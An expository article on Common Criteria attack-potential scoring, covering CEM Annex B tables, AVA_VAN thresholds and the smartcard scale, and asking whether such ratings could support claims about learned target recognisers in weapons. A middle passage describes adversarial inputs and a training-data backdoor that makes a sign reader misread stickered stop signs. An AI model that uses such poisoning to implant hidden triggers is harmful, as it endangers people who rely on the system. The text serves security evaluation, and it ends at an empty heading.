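# Common Criteria attack-potential ratings and what they offer for claims about attacks on AI in weapons

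## What does a Common Criteria certificate claim about attackers?

The Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products, from operating systems and routers to the chips in payment cards and passports. Security agencies from twelve countries, among them the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), hold the copyright jointly with the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. The current edition, CC:2022, is the first major revision since 2017. A companion volume, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM, or ISO/IEC 18045), contains the instructions evaluators follow. The board that maintains both texts is still correcting them, and in October 2025 it issued version 1.2 of its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025),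 which runs to 263 pages. The certificate database sec-certs holds 6,995 records.

The scheme exists because buyers often cannot judge a product's security themselves. The opening part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), describes owners of valuable data who lack the knowledge or resources to assess a protective measure and do not want to rely on the developer's word alone. They can look for a product that an independent laboratory has examined against published requirements. The resulting assurance applies only to one version of a defined object in a described setting, and only against attackers up to a stated strength.

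### Who takes part

The sponsor requests the evaluation, commissions the laboratory and ensures it gets the evidence it needs. The developer builds the product and supplies that evidence, such as design documents and test results. Evaluators at the laboratory examine and test the product, then send a technical report to the certification body, which runs the scheme, monitors the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The CEM, which the Common Criteria agencies publish, requires a different organisation in each role to prevent undue influence on the result, except that the sponsor and the developer may be the same company.

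How independent these organisations are of each other in practice depends on the scheme. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, national schemes in the European Union could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, which left a single EU scheme, the EUCC. atsec, a private evaluation company, now has its own certification body under the EUCC, and two of the laboratories it has approved also belong to atsec. The arrangement may well satisfy the letter of the CEM, and the certification body is accredited and officially authorised. A buyer worried about undue influence would still want to know about the connection.

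The buyer takes no part in the evaluation and sees only its output. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in *Certified products* that a certificate must always come with a certification report, which gives information about the evaluation and how to use the product securely, and a security target.

### What the laboratory evaluates

A Common Criteria evaluation examines a target of evaluation (TOE), which can be a whole product, part of one, several products together, or a technology that will never become a product. The examples in Common Criteria include a chip's cryptographic co-processor and a database application without its usual remote client software. The TOE can also be limited to certain configurations. For example, an operating system offers administrators many settings, but the guidance for the evaluated version may permit only a few of them.

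A security target is the document that sets out the security claim for one product. Its author names the assets to protect, the threats to them and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. The author then lists the security functions the product must perform, using a standardised vocabulary that lets buyers compare products. A protection profile does the same for a type of product, such as network firewalls, and developers can write their security targets to conform to it.

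Each threat consists of an attacker, a harmful action and an asset. One example in the standard is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment, paid to copy confidential files from a company network. The attacker's means are therefore specified before testing begins. The standard treats the definition of the security problem as axiomatic, so evaluators do not examine where the list of threats came from. They check that the security target is consistent and that the product and its surroundings together counter every threat on the list, but they do not have to find threats that the target's author overlooked. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can use to violate the listed requirements, so an attack that violates none of them does not count against the product.

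How closely evaluators examine a product depends on its evaluation assurance level (EAL). The part of Common Criteria (2022) on ready-made packages of requirements defines seven levels, which balance assurance against cost and feasibility. Each level sets evidence requirements covering how much of the design the developer discloses, how thoroughly the developer and laboratory test the product, and how well the developer protects it during development. EAL1 suits products whose threats are not regarded as serious. EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to retrofit to an existing product line. From EAL5 upwards, the developer has to supply semi-formal design descriptions.

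The EAL also sets the strength of attacker that the product must resist, but a higher EAL does not always mean a stronger attacker. The attacker is "Basic" at EAL1, EAL2 and EAL3, "Enhanced-Basic" at EAL4 and "Moderate" at EAL5. A developer who moves a product from EAL2 to EAL3 therefore gets more evidence about resistance to the same attacker. A sponsor may also keep the EAL and raise only the vulnerability analysis. Catalogues mark such additions with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". The vulnerability analysis is therefore a better guide than the EAL to which attackers a product resists, and the US scheme has moved away from EALs.

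Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that the arrangement under which member countries accept one another's certificates covers only EAL1 and EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a protection profile that the members developed together. A claim about a stronger attacker may be sound and still not be recognized in another member country under this arrangement.

### What a vulnerability analysis concludes

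Common Criteria rates attackers by attack potential, which it defines as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. Evaluators estimate it from the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. Because attacks are rated on the same scale, an evaluator can judge whether a given attacker could carry out a given attack.

For the analysis at EAL2, the evaluators first check that they have the right version of the product in the right configuration. They search public sources, such as research papers and specialist publications, for weaknesses in it. They also search the design documents and user guidance for ways to bypass the protective functions, tamper with them, attack them directly or exploit a user's mistakes. They write penetration tests based on what they found, detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat, and run them. Then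 they decide, as the CEM requires, whether the product in its stated environment withstands an attacker of Basic attack potential.

A product fails if the tests find an attack that an attacker at the claimed level could carry out. If an attack works but only a stronger attacker could carry it out, the product passes, and the flaw is called a residual vulnerability. A product can therefore hold a valid certificate even though the laboratory has demonstrated a working attack on it. The evaluators record the flaw in their technical report, but that report goes to the certification body and may contain sensitive material, so the buyer may not learn of it.

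A statement of this form is a bounded-adversary claim, meaning that the system withstands every attack that needs no more than a stated amount of resources, *B*. The evaluators have tried a finite list of attacks, which cannot establish the claim by itself. The justification for concluding that no attack within the limit would succeed is the quality of their search, which depends on how well they understand the design and how much they know about attacks on products of that type. Common Criteria acknowledges that many of its criteria call for expert judgement, and that consistency is harder to achieve for those criteria.

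### What the claim leaves out

The claim does not cover functions outside the TOE. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole, but this mistake is easy to make because catalogues often list certified items under the name of the commercial product. Some certification bodies reduce the gap between the TOE and the product. The body at FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, instructs evaluators to consider certain components outside the TOE, such as those that come with the product and that the user cannot easily replace, and to search public databases for flaws in them.

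Evaluators scrutinise the product's surroundings even less. They accept the assumptions in the security target without testing them, although they may object to one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The standard's examples include the assumptions that users will not write down their passwords and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. If the security target assumes that only authorised staff have physical access, evaluators may exclude physical tampering from the attacks they test in the vulnerability analysis. The same device in an unlocked cabinet would then have the same certificate, although nobody had tested whether it resists tampering by a passer-by.

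Components from other suppliers can be left out of the evaluation in the same way. When the evidence for such a component is unavailable, the author of the security target has to place it in the environment and state as an objective that it works as intended. Evaluators then assume that it does. If a product contains a neural network from a supplier who will not disclose how it was trained, this rule would allow the rest of the product to pass without an evaluation of the network, which is the part most in doubt.

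Before relying on a pass verdict, the buyer must compare the threats in the security target with their own, make their site match the stated environment and follow the developer's guidance for installation and use. The assurance does not hold if any of these conditions fails. It also declines over time as new weaknesses are found. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its *Common Criteria* bulletins, warned of a critical vulnerability in a certified Cisco router and advised users to move to a newer software version. After such a discovery the old result may no longer be valid, even if the laboratory made no mistake, and restoring the assurance takes a re-evaluation.

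### Learned components and opponents who choose the input

A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises road signs, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) describe how a developer chooses an untrained model, a data set and a training algorithm, then repeats the training until the model performs well enough on test data. All three work at the BSI, the agency responsible for Germany's part in the CC. They stress that people usually cannot understand the reasons for a trained network's outputs, even when it performs well. This matters for a bounded-adversary claim because evaluators of conventional products rely on design documents when they look for attacks, and a table of several million trained weights does not explain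 a design in the way those documents do.

Learned components also have a weakness of their own, the adversarial input. This is a digital or physical input that someone has designed to make the component err, such as an image file with slightly altered pixels or a sticker on a real object.

Testers usually describe a learned component by its error rate on a sample of inputs, but that rate does not show how easily an attacker can cause an error. In one case in Berghoff and colleagues, an attacker slips manipulated pictures into the training data of a sign reader. The trained network reads ordinary stop and speed-limit signs correctly, but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester photographs 10,000 stop signs at random, none with a yellow note, and the network reads them all correctly. The tester can infer with 95%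 confidence that the error rate on stop signs from the same roads is below about 0.03%, since at any higher rate at least 95% of such samples would contain an error. That inference is sound, but an attacker can still cause an error every time by putting a yellow note on a stop sign.

An error rate is an average that weights each input by how often it occurs. An opponent's chance of causing an error depends on whether any input that causes it exists, and on how hard it is to find and produce one. An input that almost never occurs by accident adds almost nothing to the average, but an opponent may be able to make it for a few cents. The example uses poisoned training data because that makes it easy to follow, but adversarial inputs also work against networks that nobody has tampered with.

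Test practice has begun to reflect the distinction. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States assess a component's performance and its exposure to deliberate attack as separate tasks. They want the assessors to be independent of the development team, much as in the CEM. Their procedure produces a list of risks and possible remedies, not a verdict that the system resists attackers up to a certain strength.

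A verdict of that kind would be valuable for a weapon. Some weapons carry, or could carry, a target recogniser, a learned component that detects and classifies objects in the weapon's sensor data, and the people it observes have strong reasons to deceive it. Can anyone justify a claim that such a component resists attacks up to a given level of effort, as a laboratory can for a smartcard? Assumptions about the environment already make this harder than it is for a smartcard. A security target for a product in a locked server room can assume that no intruder will get in. But an opponent partly controls the scene that a target recogniser observes, and can paint vehicles, cover them or park decoys beside them. A security target that assumed nobody would do so would exclude the main threat from the evaluation.

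## How is an attack turned into points?

Each level of attack potential corresponds to a range of points. Evaluators calculate the points using a procedure in Annex B of Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). They look for possible weaknesses, test them, score the attacks that work and compare the scores with the level claimed in the security target. The annex is guidance, so a certification body can prescribe a different method for a particular type of product.

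### Finding and testing weaknesses

Evaluators look for potential vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses they suspect in the product and know a way to attack. They notice some while reading the design documents for other parts of the evaluation and find the rest by a deliberate search. The thoroughness of that search depends on which of five components of the standard, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the security target claims. The table combines the annex's list of components with the EALs that include them, which come from errata by CCMB, the board that maintains the standard.

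| Component | Included in | The product must resist an attacker of | A residual vulnerability needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Basic potential | Enhanced-Basic potential |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | High | Beyond High |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 specify the same attacker and differ only in how thoroughly the evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1 they search public sources. At AVA_VAN.2 they also search the design documents and user guidance, without a fixed plan. At AVA_VAN.3 they concentrate on areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that an error seems likely. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they must work through all the evidence, including the implementation (for software, the source code), using a method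 they describe in advance. Under the annex, evaluators at AVA_VAN.3 and above should also know the relevant conference proceedings and university theses.

Since the errata, evaluators also look for published weaknesses in the third-party components that the developer lists and in outside products on which the TOE depends. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires evaluators to report which databases they searched and asks for their search terms and criteria for dismissing results. They should repeat the search if 30 days or more pass before the final report has cleared review.

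Evaluators consider bypassing, tampering, direct attack and misuse. They also consider monitoring, in which the attacker reads secrets from side effects such as the chip's power consumption. The vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself, and evaluators check only that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly.

The evaluators then rank the candidate weaknesses by how likely each is to exist, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give. They drop any that the product's operating environment rules out. They test the rest by acting as an attacker at the claimed level, and need not test attacks that require a stronger attacker. If a few trials show how many attempts the attacker would need, they can replace part of a test with a calculation.

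If an experiment only partly succeeds, for example by revealing a few bits of a secret key, the evaluators have to work out how an attacker would get the rest and include that effort in the score. They produce a step-by-step script for repeating the attack on another unit, but often estimate the effort of repeating it instead of carrying it out in full. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the discovery of an attack and its repetition separately and adds the two, whereas the general scale gives a single score to the whole effort.

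### The five factors

Evaluators award points for each of five factors and add them up. The table gives every step with its value.

| Factor | Step | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
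| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: no particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient: familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product | 3 |
| | Expert: familiar with the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and with techniques for devising new attacks | 6 |
| | Multiple experts: distinct steps need experts in different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: available to anyone, for example on the internet | 0 |
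| | Restricted: shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive: confined to particular teams at the developer | 7 |
| | Critical: known to a few individuals under tight control | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: no risk of detection and no difficulty getting enough units | 0 |
| | Easy: less than a day of access and fewer than 10 units | 1 |
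| | Moderate: less than a month of access and fewer than 100 units | 4 |
| | Difficult: at least a month of access or at least 100 units | 10 |
| | None: the attacker cannot get enough access or enough units | Not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard: readily available, such as free software | 0 |
| | Specialised: obtainable without undue effort, such as power analysis tools | 4 |
| | Bespoke: specially made, very expensive or under controlled distribution | 7 |
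| | Multiple bespoke: distinct steps need different bespoke equipment | 9 |

The errata correct several cross-references in the annex and leave these values as they were.

Elapsed time covers everything from suspecting the weakness to carrying out the attack. Evaluators estimate it for the worst case, which presumably means the shortest time, since that is worst for the product's owner.

Expertise is general skill, such as understanding how internet protocols fail, while knowledge is specific to the product being evaluated. If an attack needs several levels of expertise, only the highest counts. Evaluators use "multiple experts" only when an attack needs expertise in strictly different fields, and the annex gives hardware manipulation and cryptography as an example. For knowledge, too, only the highest level counts, and the level depends on how closely the developer guards the information.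 A product built from open-source code may therefore score 0 for knowledge even if the attack requires a detailed understanding of its design.

The window of opportunity matters most if the attacker risks detection or destroys units during the attack. If the chips usually break, the attacker has to find more of them. The level "None" has no points because it ends the scoring. It applies, for example, if an attack needs two weeks at the device and guards patrol the site too often for anyone to stay there that long unnoticed.

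Evaluators can also choose values between the steps. An attack that takes 20 units is close to the boundary between "easy" and "moderate", so they may award 2 or 3 points for it. They can do the same if a developer has altered a publicly available design, since an attacker then knows most but not all of it.

### From the sum to a verdict

The sum of the points places the attack in one of five ranges, and that range determines the highest component the product can still meet.

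| Sum | Potential the attack requires | Highest component still met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The label in the second column describes the attack, and the product's resistance is one level lower. In the annex's example, a 21-point attack breaks a product that claims AVA_VAN.5. The attack requires High potential, so the product resists only attackers with up to Moderate potential and fails AVA_VAN.5.

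An invented example is an office router whose security target says that only administrators can change its settings. An evaluator discovers that an overlong request to the login page lets the sender in without a password. Finding the flaw and building a reliable attack took an expert three weeks, which scores 4 points for time and 6 for expertise. The developer publishes the router's software, so knowledge scores 0. The attacker needs one router to practise on and an hour on the office network, which counts as easy access and scores 1. A laptop with free software is standard equipment and scores 0. The total is 11, so the attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential. The router passes if it claims AVA_VAN.2, and the flaw becomes a residual vulnerability, but it fails if it claims AVA_VAN.3. The *Vulnerability Assessment Guide* hosted by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology,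 works through realistic attack scenarios and calculates their attack potential.

The rule has a short mathematical form. Let P(a) be the points for a successful attack a, and let T be the lowest sum that the claimed component tolerates, which is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. The product passes if

min P(a) ≥ T,

where the minimum runs over all the successful attacks that the evaluators know of. The threshold T thus plays the part of the limit *B* in a bounded-adversary claim. An attack that nobody has found can only make the true minimum lower. Even if every score is right, the result is therefore an upper limit on the product's resistance.

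### Which attack counts

A product fails if any successful attack scores below the threshold, so the lowest-scoring attack decides the verdict. The same weakness often has several possible scores, because the factors can substitute for one another. Suppose a commercial analysis tool, which counts as specialised equipment, lets a merely proficient person break the router in a week. Equipment now gets 4 points, but time falls to 1 and expertise to 3, and with 1 point for access the total is 9. The router no longer meets even AVA_VAN.2, though an evaluator who had scored only the expert's attack would have passed it.

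Adding people can also lower the score. The table has no entry for team size, and several proficient people working together still count as proficient, for 3 points. If elapsed time means calendar time, a team that divides the work may therefore score lower than one person working alone.

Free tools have a larger effect. Common Criteria notes that the usual link between expertise and equipment no longer holds once others have built and distributed tools that anyone can use. If someone publishes a working program for the attack on the router, a layman can run it in an afternoon, and the sum drops from 9 to 1. The router hasn't changed, but the score describes the effort an attack takes at the time of the evaluation.

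Weaknesses can also combine. Suppose an attack on another product takes an expert six weeks and requires sensitive design documents, with easy access and standard equipment. It scores 7 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 21, which is high enough for the product to meet an AVA_VAN.4 claim. Now suppose the product also has a minor flaw that lets a proficient person download those documents in two days. The attacker no longer needs inside knowledge, so the combined attack scores 7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 14 and the product fails. The annex notes that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, but it gives no formula for combining them, and evaluators have to think of the combination themselves. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry association for secure devices, describes multi-part attacks as "not really considered".

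For each exploitable or residual vulnerability, evaluators report its source, the security requirement it violates, a description, whether an attacker could exploit it in the stated environment, and the points for each factor. They can list a residual vulnerability without testing it if analysis supports the conclusion that an attack would need more than the claimed potential. The list may therefore include both attacks that worked in the laboratory and attacks that were rated by analysis alone.

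CSEC asks evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities one level above the claim, on the grounds that evaluators would rarely recognise harder ones. A known attack worth 15 points could therefore go unreported for a product at AVA_VAN.2. Even if the report listed no residual vulnerabilities, a buyer could not conclude that the product would withstand a Moderate attacker.

### Why motivation gets no points

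The annex describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, yet the table has no row for motivation. According to the annex, motivation can indicate how likely an attack is, how valuable the asset is to the attacker or the owner, or how much skill and money an attacker is willing to commit.

The first two meanings of motivation, the likelihood of an attack and the value of the asset, are hard to quantify. Evaluators can hardly derive a probability from motivation except when an attack is either imminent or not expected at all, and the value of an asset is subjective. The third meaning overlaps with factors already in the table, since an attacker willing to commit more resources will bring more time, skill and equipment. The annex does not explicitly present these points as its reasons for leaving motivation out of the sum, but they make the omission sensible.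 Adding points for motivation would also rate an attack as harder when the attacker is more eager, although eagerness does not make the attack harder.

Motivation matters earlier, when someone decides which AVA_VAN component to claim. A developer who expects determined attackers should choose a higher one. A protection profile writer may even quantify motivation if the setting is well enough known. The annex suggests choosing a component by using the table in reverse. The writer lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each one and takes the highest score. If that score is Moderate, the claim has to be AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

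Evaluators accept the list of threats as given, so a developer who underestimates how much effort opponents will put in can receive a certificate that is correct but of little use.

### What kind of number the sum is

The annex says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for particular technologies and environments. Evaluators should ask the certification body for guidance. The annex does not explain how the values were chosen or cite data on how long real attacks take.

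Adding the points implies exchange rates between very different things. Needing knowledge that only a few people hold adds 11 points, slightly more than the 10 for three months of work. Needing 100 units of the product also adds 10, and needing a single piece of bespoke equipment adds as much as two months of work. These rates may be reasonable for some products, but the same rates are unlikely to suit both a smartcard and a firewall.

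The sum is best understood as an ordinal judgement. It ranks attacks by effort but doesn't measure the distance between them, so a score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 10. Even the ranking depends partly on the values in the table. If one attack needs at least as much as another on every factor, it will never score lower under any table that gives more points for harder steps. But if one attack needs more time and the other more expertise, a certification body could reverse their order by adjusting the table. The points for time also stop at 19, so an attack taking seven months and one taking seven years get the same number of points for time.

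The sum leaves out motivation, so it also doesn't give the probability that someone will attack. An attack rated at 2 points may never happen if nobody wants what the product protects.

Chance affects the score mainly through the time and the number of units that repeated attempts use up, so the score is not a success rate. In the annex's worked example, users of a system choose a pass number of four to six different digits, with no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. The worst case is four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. A lock limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the 2,513 guesses needed on average take about 42 hours. Each guess has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, which affects the score only through those 42 hours, worth 1 point.

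The example also shows how loosely the table can be applied. It assumes easy access but gives a total of 1, which leaves out the point the table adds for easy access. The table also limits easy access to less than a day, so a strict evaluator might count 42 hours as moderate access, worth 4 points, and arrive at 5. The example calls the result lower than Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in the table of ranges. These discrepancies don't change the verdict, because any total below 10 fails every component. Near a threshold, though, a 4-point difference between evaluators acting in good faith could turn a fail into a pass.

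Two invented attacks on a device in an office show what information is lost when the points are added. In the first, a layman uses a free program to guess a six-digit code at a login page that is open to the internet. The page accepts only one guess a minute in total, however many computers are used, and nobody monitors it. On average the attacker needs 500,000 guesses, which take about 347 days. In the second, an expert has obtained confidential design documents from a former employee of the developer. With purchased measuring equipment and brief access to the device, the expert extracts its secret key in four days.

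| Factor | Guessing the code | Extracting the key |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 19 | 19 |

Both attacks require Moderate potential, so the device passes at AVA_VAN.3 and fails at AVA_VAN.4 whichever one the evaluators find. But the attacks pose very different problems for the owner. Millions of people could guess codes, while only someone with the stolen documents could extract the key in this way. The owner also has months to notice the failed guesses, but the expert finishes within a week. Locking the account after ten wrong guesses would stop only the guesser.

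A weaker countermeasure, changing the code every 30 days, shows why the missing success rate matters. The table would then seem to put the window of opportunity at "None", because the attack needs 347 days on average. The annex gives a similar example, a key that changes every week when the attack needs two weeks. Yet in 30 days the guesser can try 43,200 of the million codes, a 4.3% chance of success. Over twelve such periods the chance is about 41%, compared with 52% if the code never changes. An evaluator who followed the table literally would call the attack impossible. The annex lets evaluators depart from the calculated rating if an attack depends on unlikely chance events, but they would have to notice the problem first.

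The sum also doesn't measure how far the damage spreads. If every device of a model contains the same key, the expert can open all of them with four days of work, while the guesser has to start again with each device. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" in slides that contrast smartcards with connected devices.

Under the annex, whoever writes a security target can specify the attackers' means factor by factor, for instance as experts in the technology who have specialised equipment, instead of giving a single overall level. From a claim in that form, a buyer could tell whether the developer had considered someone like the expert with the stolen documents, which they could not tell from a claim of resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

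## Why do smartcards have their own scale?

For smartcards, European certification bodies have replaced the CEM's table with their own. It appears in the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance, which the EU scheme reissued as its own document in February 2025. When this version was published, the European Cybersecurity Certification Group had endorsed it but the European Commission had not yet adopted it. This version differs only slightly from the one the Commission adopted in January 2024.

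### Finding an attack and repeating it

A bank that issues smartcards gives many strangers copies of the same chip. Breaking into that chip for the first time may take a skilled team months. If the team then publishes a script online, someone with far less skill can repeat the attack on another card. The bank has to plan for both the first break and the repeat attacks. A single score for the whole effort would not distinguish them, so smartcard evaluators score the two phases separately.

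Identification is the work of creating the attack and demonstrating it on the product, including building any special equipment. It produces a step-by-step script, which a different attacker follows on another copy of the product during exploitation. Suppose an attack uses a laser to disturb a chip while the chip checks a PIN. During identification, the attacker has to find the right moment and the right spot on the chip, perhaps by reverse engineering the software from the chip's power consumption. The script records both, so the second attacker may only have to time the pulse.

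This assumes the worst case, in which every later attacker has the script. A footnote in the guidance notes that criminals who attack for profit may not share their methods with rival gangs.

| Factor | Step | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
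| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical: confined to teams with a strict need to know | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+: confined to a few individuals | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
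| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The thresholds apply to the sum of both phases, so they are higher than in the CEM.

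| The product resists attackers of | Component met | Lowest successful attack, CEM | Lowest successful attack, smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | None | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | AVA_VAN.5 | 25 or more | 31 or more |

The smartcard scale's time steps are finer than those of the general CEM scale only at the short end, where they separate an hour from a day. Time also counts for less. A very long attack can earn 19 of the 25 points for AVA_VAN.5 from time alone on the general scale, but at most 16 of 31 on the smartcard scale.

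Adding the phases gives up part of what the split was meant to provide. The table scores two invented attacks on a payment card.

| Factor | Laser attack: identification | Laser attack: exploitation | Measurement attack: identification | Measurement attack: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
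| Equipment | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phase total | 26 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

Both attacks score 31, so a card with either weakness can still meet AVA_VAN.5. But once the scripts are public, a layman with cheap equipment can repeat the laser attack in a day, while the measurement attack still takes an expert more than a month per card. The bank would much prefer a card with the measurement weakness, but the certificate lists the same component for both.

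In the extreme case, where identification reveals a master key that every card shares, the scale gives exploitation no points because the script can contain the key. The attack must then score at least 31 points in identification alone for the card to meet AVA_VAN.5.

### Samples, prices and test chips

A smartcard attacker buys or steals cards and works on them in private, so the smartcard scale replaces the CEM's window of opportunity with the number of samples the attack requires. An attack may need many samples because it fails on some cards, destroys others or combines data from several.

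An attack counts as not practical if it needs more than a certain number of samples. With *n* cards produced and logarithms to base 10, the limit for identification is the smaller of 2,000 and n / (1 + (log n)²), rounded down. For exploitation it is the smaller of 500 and n / (1 + (log n)³). For 20,000 cards the limits are 1,025 and 248. Any factor rated "not practical" gives the product a High rating against that attack.

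The smartcard scale also makes some of the CEM's vaguer categories easier to apply. As a guide, equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. Experts can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones, whereas proficient attackers follow existing procedures and adjust the settings. Evaluators have to rate the expertise that people outside the laboratory would need, so a procedure the laboratory developed privately does not lower an attack's rating.

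Open samples are chips that the developer supplies for testing. Evaluators can run their own software on them and bypass some of the countermeasures. A related type is samples with known secrets, where evaluators know or choose the secret key and can check whether an attack has recovered it.

These samples save a great deal of time. To attack a chip with light, evaluators may have to try many combinations of beam width, energy, position and timing, and the chip may disable itself when it detects an attack. On an open sample they can search for weak spots without that risk, then target them on the real product. Some attacks depend on such samples. For example, to train a neural network to read a key from measurements, the attacker needs a chip whose key is known.

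Real attackers may not have these samples, so evaluators calculate the score twice. They first score the estimated effort of the attack without the samples. They then score the attack they carried out with the samples, adding points for how hard the samples are to obtain. The lower score normally counts.

Suppose an attack without open samples takes an expert more than a month, restricted information, 50 chips and a laser workstation. Identification scores 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 17. With open samples, the evaluators need less than a month and fewer than ten chips, which scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 13 before the points for the samples. If the developer guards the samples as sensitive, the samples add 5 points, for a total of 18. The rating uses the lower figure, 17, and 9 points for exploitation bring the attack to 26, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4. If the developer instead lends open samples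 to customers under a non-disclosure agreement, the samples add only 2 points. Identification then scores 15, the attack scores 24, and the same chip meets only AVA_VAN.3.

If the developer already sells a similar product with fewer countermeasures that can be used in place of the open sample, evaluators also have to take its availability into account when they assign points.

Attacks that would be impractical without the samples are an exception. If the samples are not public and the developer formally declares that users cannot access the relevant function in the field, the evaluators discard the score obtained with the samples and rate the attack as not practical.

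### How scores stay current

A new technique may take a year to develop, but applying it to the next chip can take a week. Evaluators give points for the development time and, where relevant, the expertise only until a date that the certification body sets. The 2024 text of the Joint Interpretation Library assumes that certification bodies in different countries will agree on when an attack is "mature". Without that agreement, the same chip could pass in one country and fail in another.

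Ageing can move a product by more than one level. If developing the technique accounted for most of the time and expertise in the 26-point attack above, and a proficient person needs less than a week after the cut-off date, identification falls from 17 to 11 and the total from 26 to 20. A new evaluation of an identical chip could then support only AVA_VAN.2. The rule keeps scores from counting difficulty that attackers no longer face, but it depends on the certification body noticing in time. If criminals share a technique before the body sets the date, scores overstate the product's resistance until it does.

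The scale has a step for attacks that take more than four months, but evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three attacking a product. They may use that step only if they can extrapolate from measurements, not from intuition or a lucky success. For example, if tests show that an attack needs about 12 million measurements and the card allows one per second, the attack would take 139 days, so the evaluators could award the extra points without running it in full. If the developer challenges a sound extrapolation, the laboratory has to do further tests beyond its planned work.

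Whether an attack is too slow to be useful depends on the system around the card. A week-long attack is impractical if the bank deactivates individual keys within days of a reported loss, but a year-long attack may still be useful if all cards share a system-wide key. Where evaluators need a general limit, the guidance suggests three to five years, which is about how long a generation of cards stays in use.

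After the vulnerability analysis, testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months. Testing a product built on a certified chip should take one to three. Laboratories can deviate from these figures if they give the certification body their reasons.

A claim about attackers who have more than four months is therefore based on roughly three months of testing. A shared catalogue of attack methods helps make up for the shorter testing time by letting each evaluation draw on years of earlier work. Laboratories have to consider every method in the catalogue and choose the relevant ones with the certification body, which also holds more detailed descriptions.

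### What changes for a payment terminal

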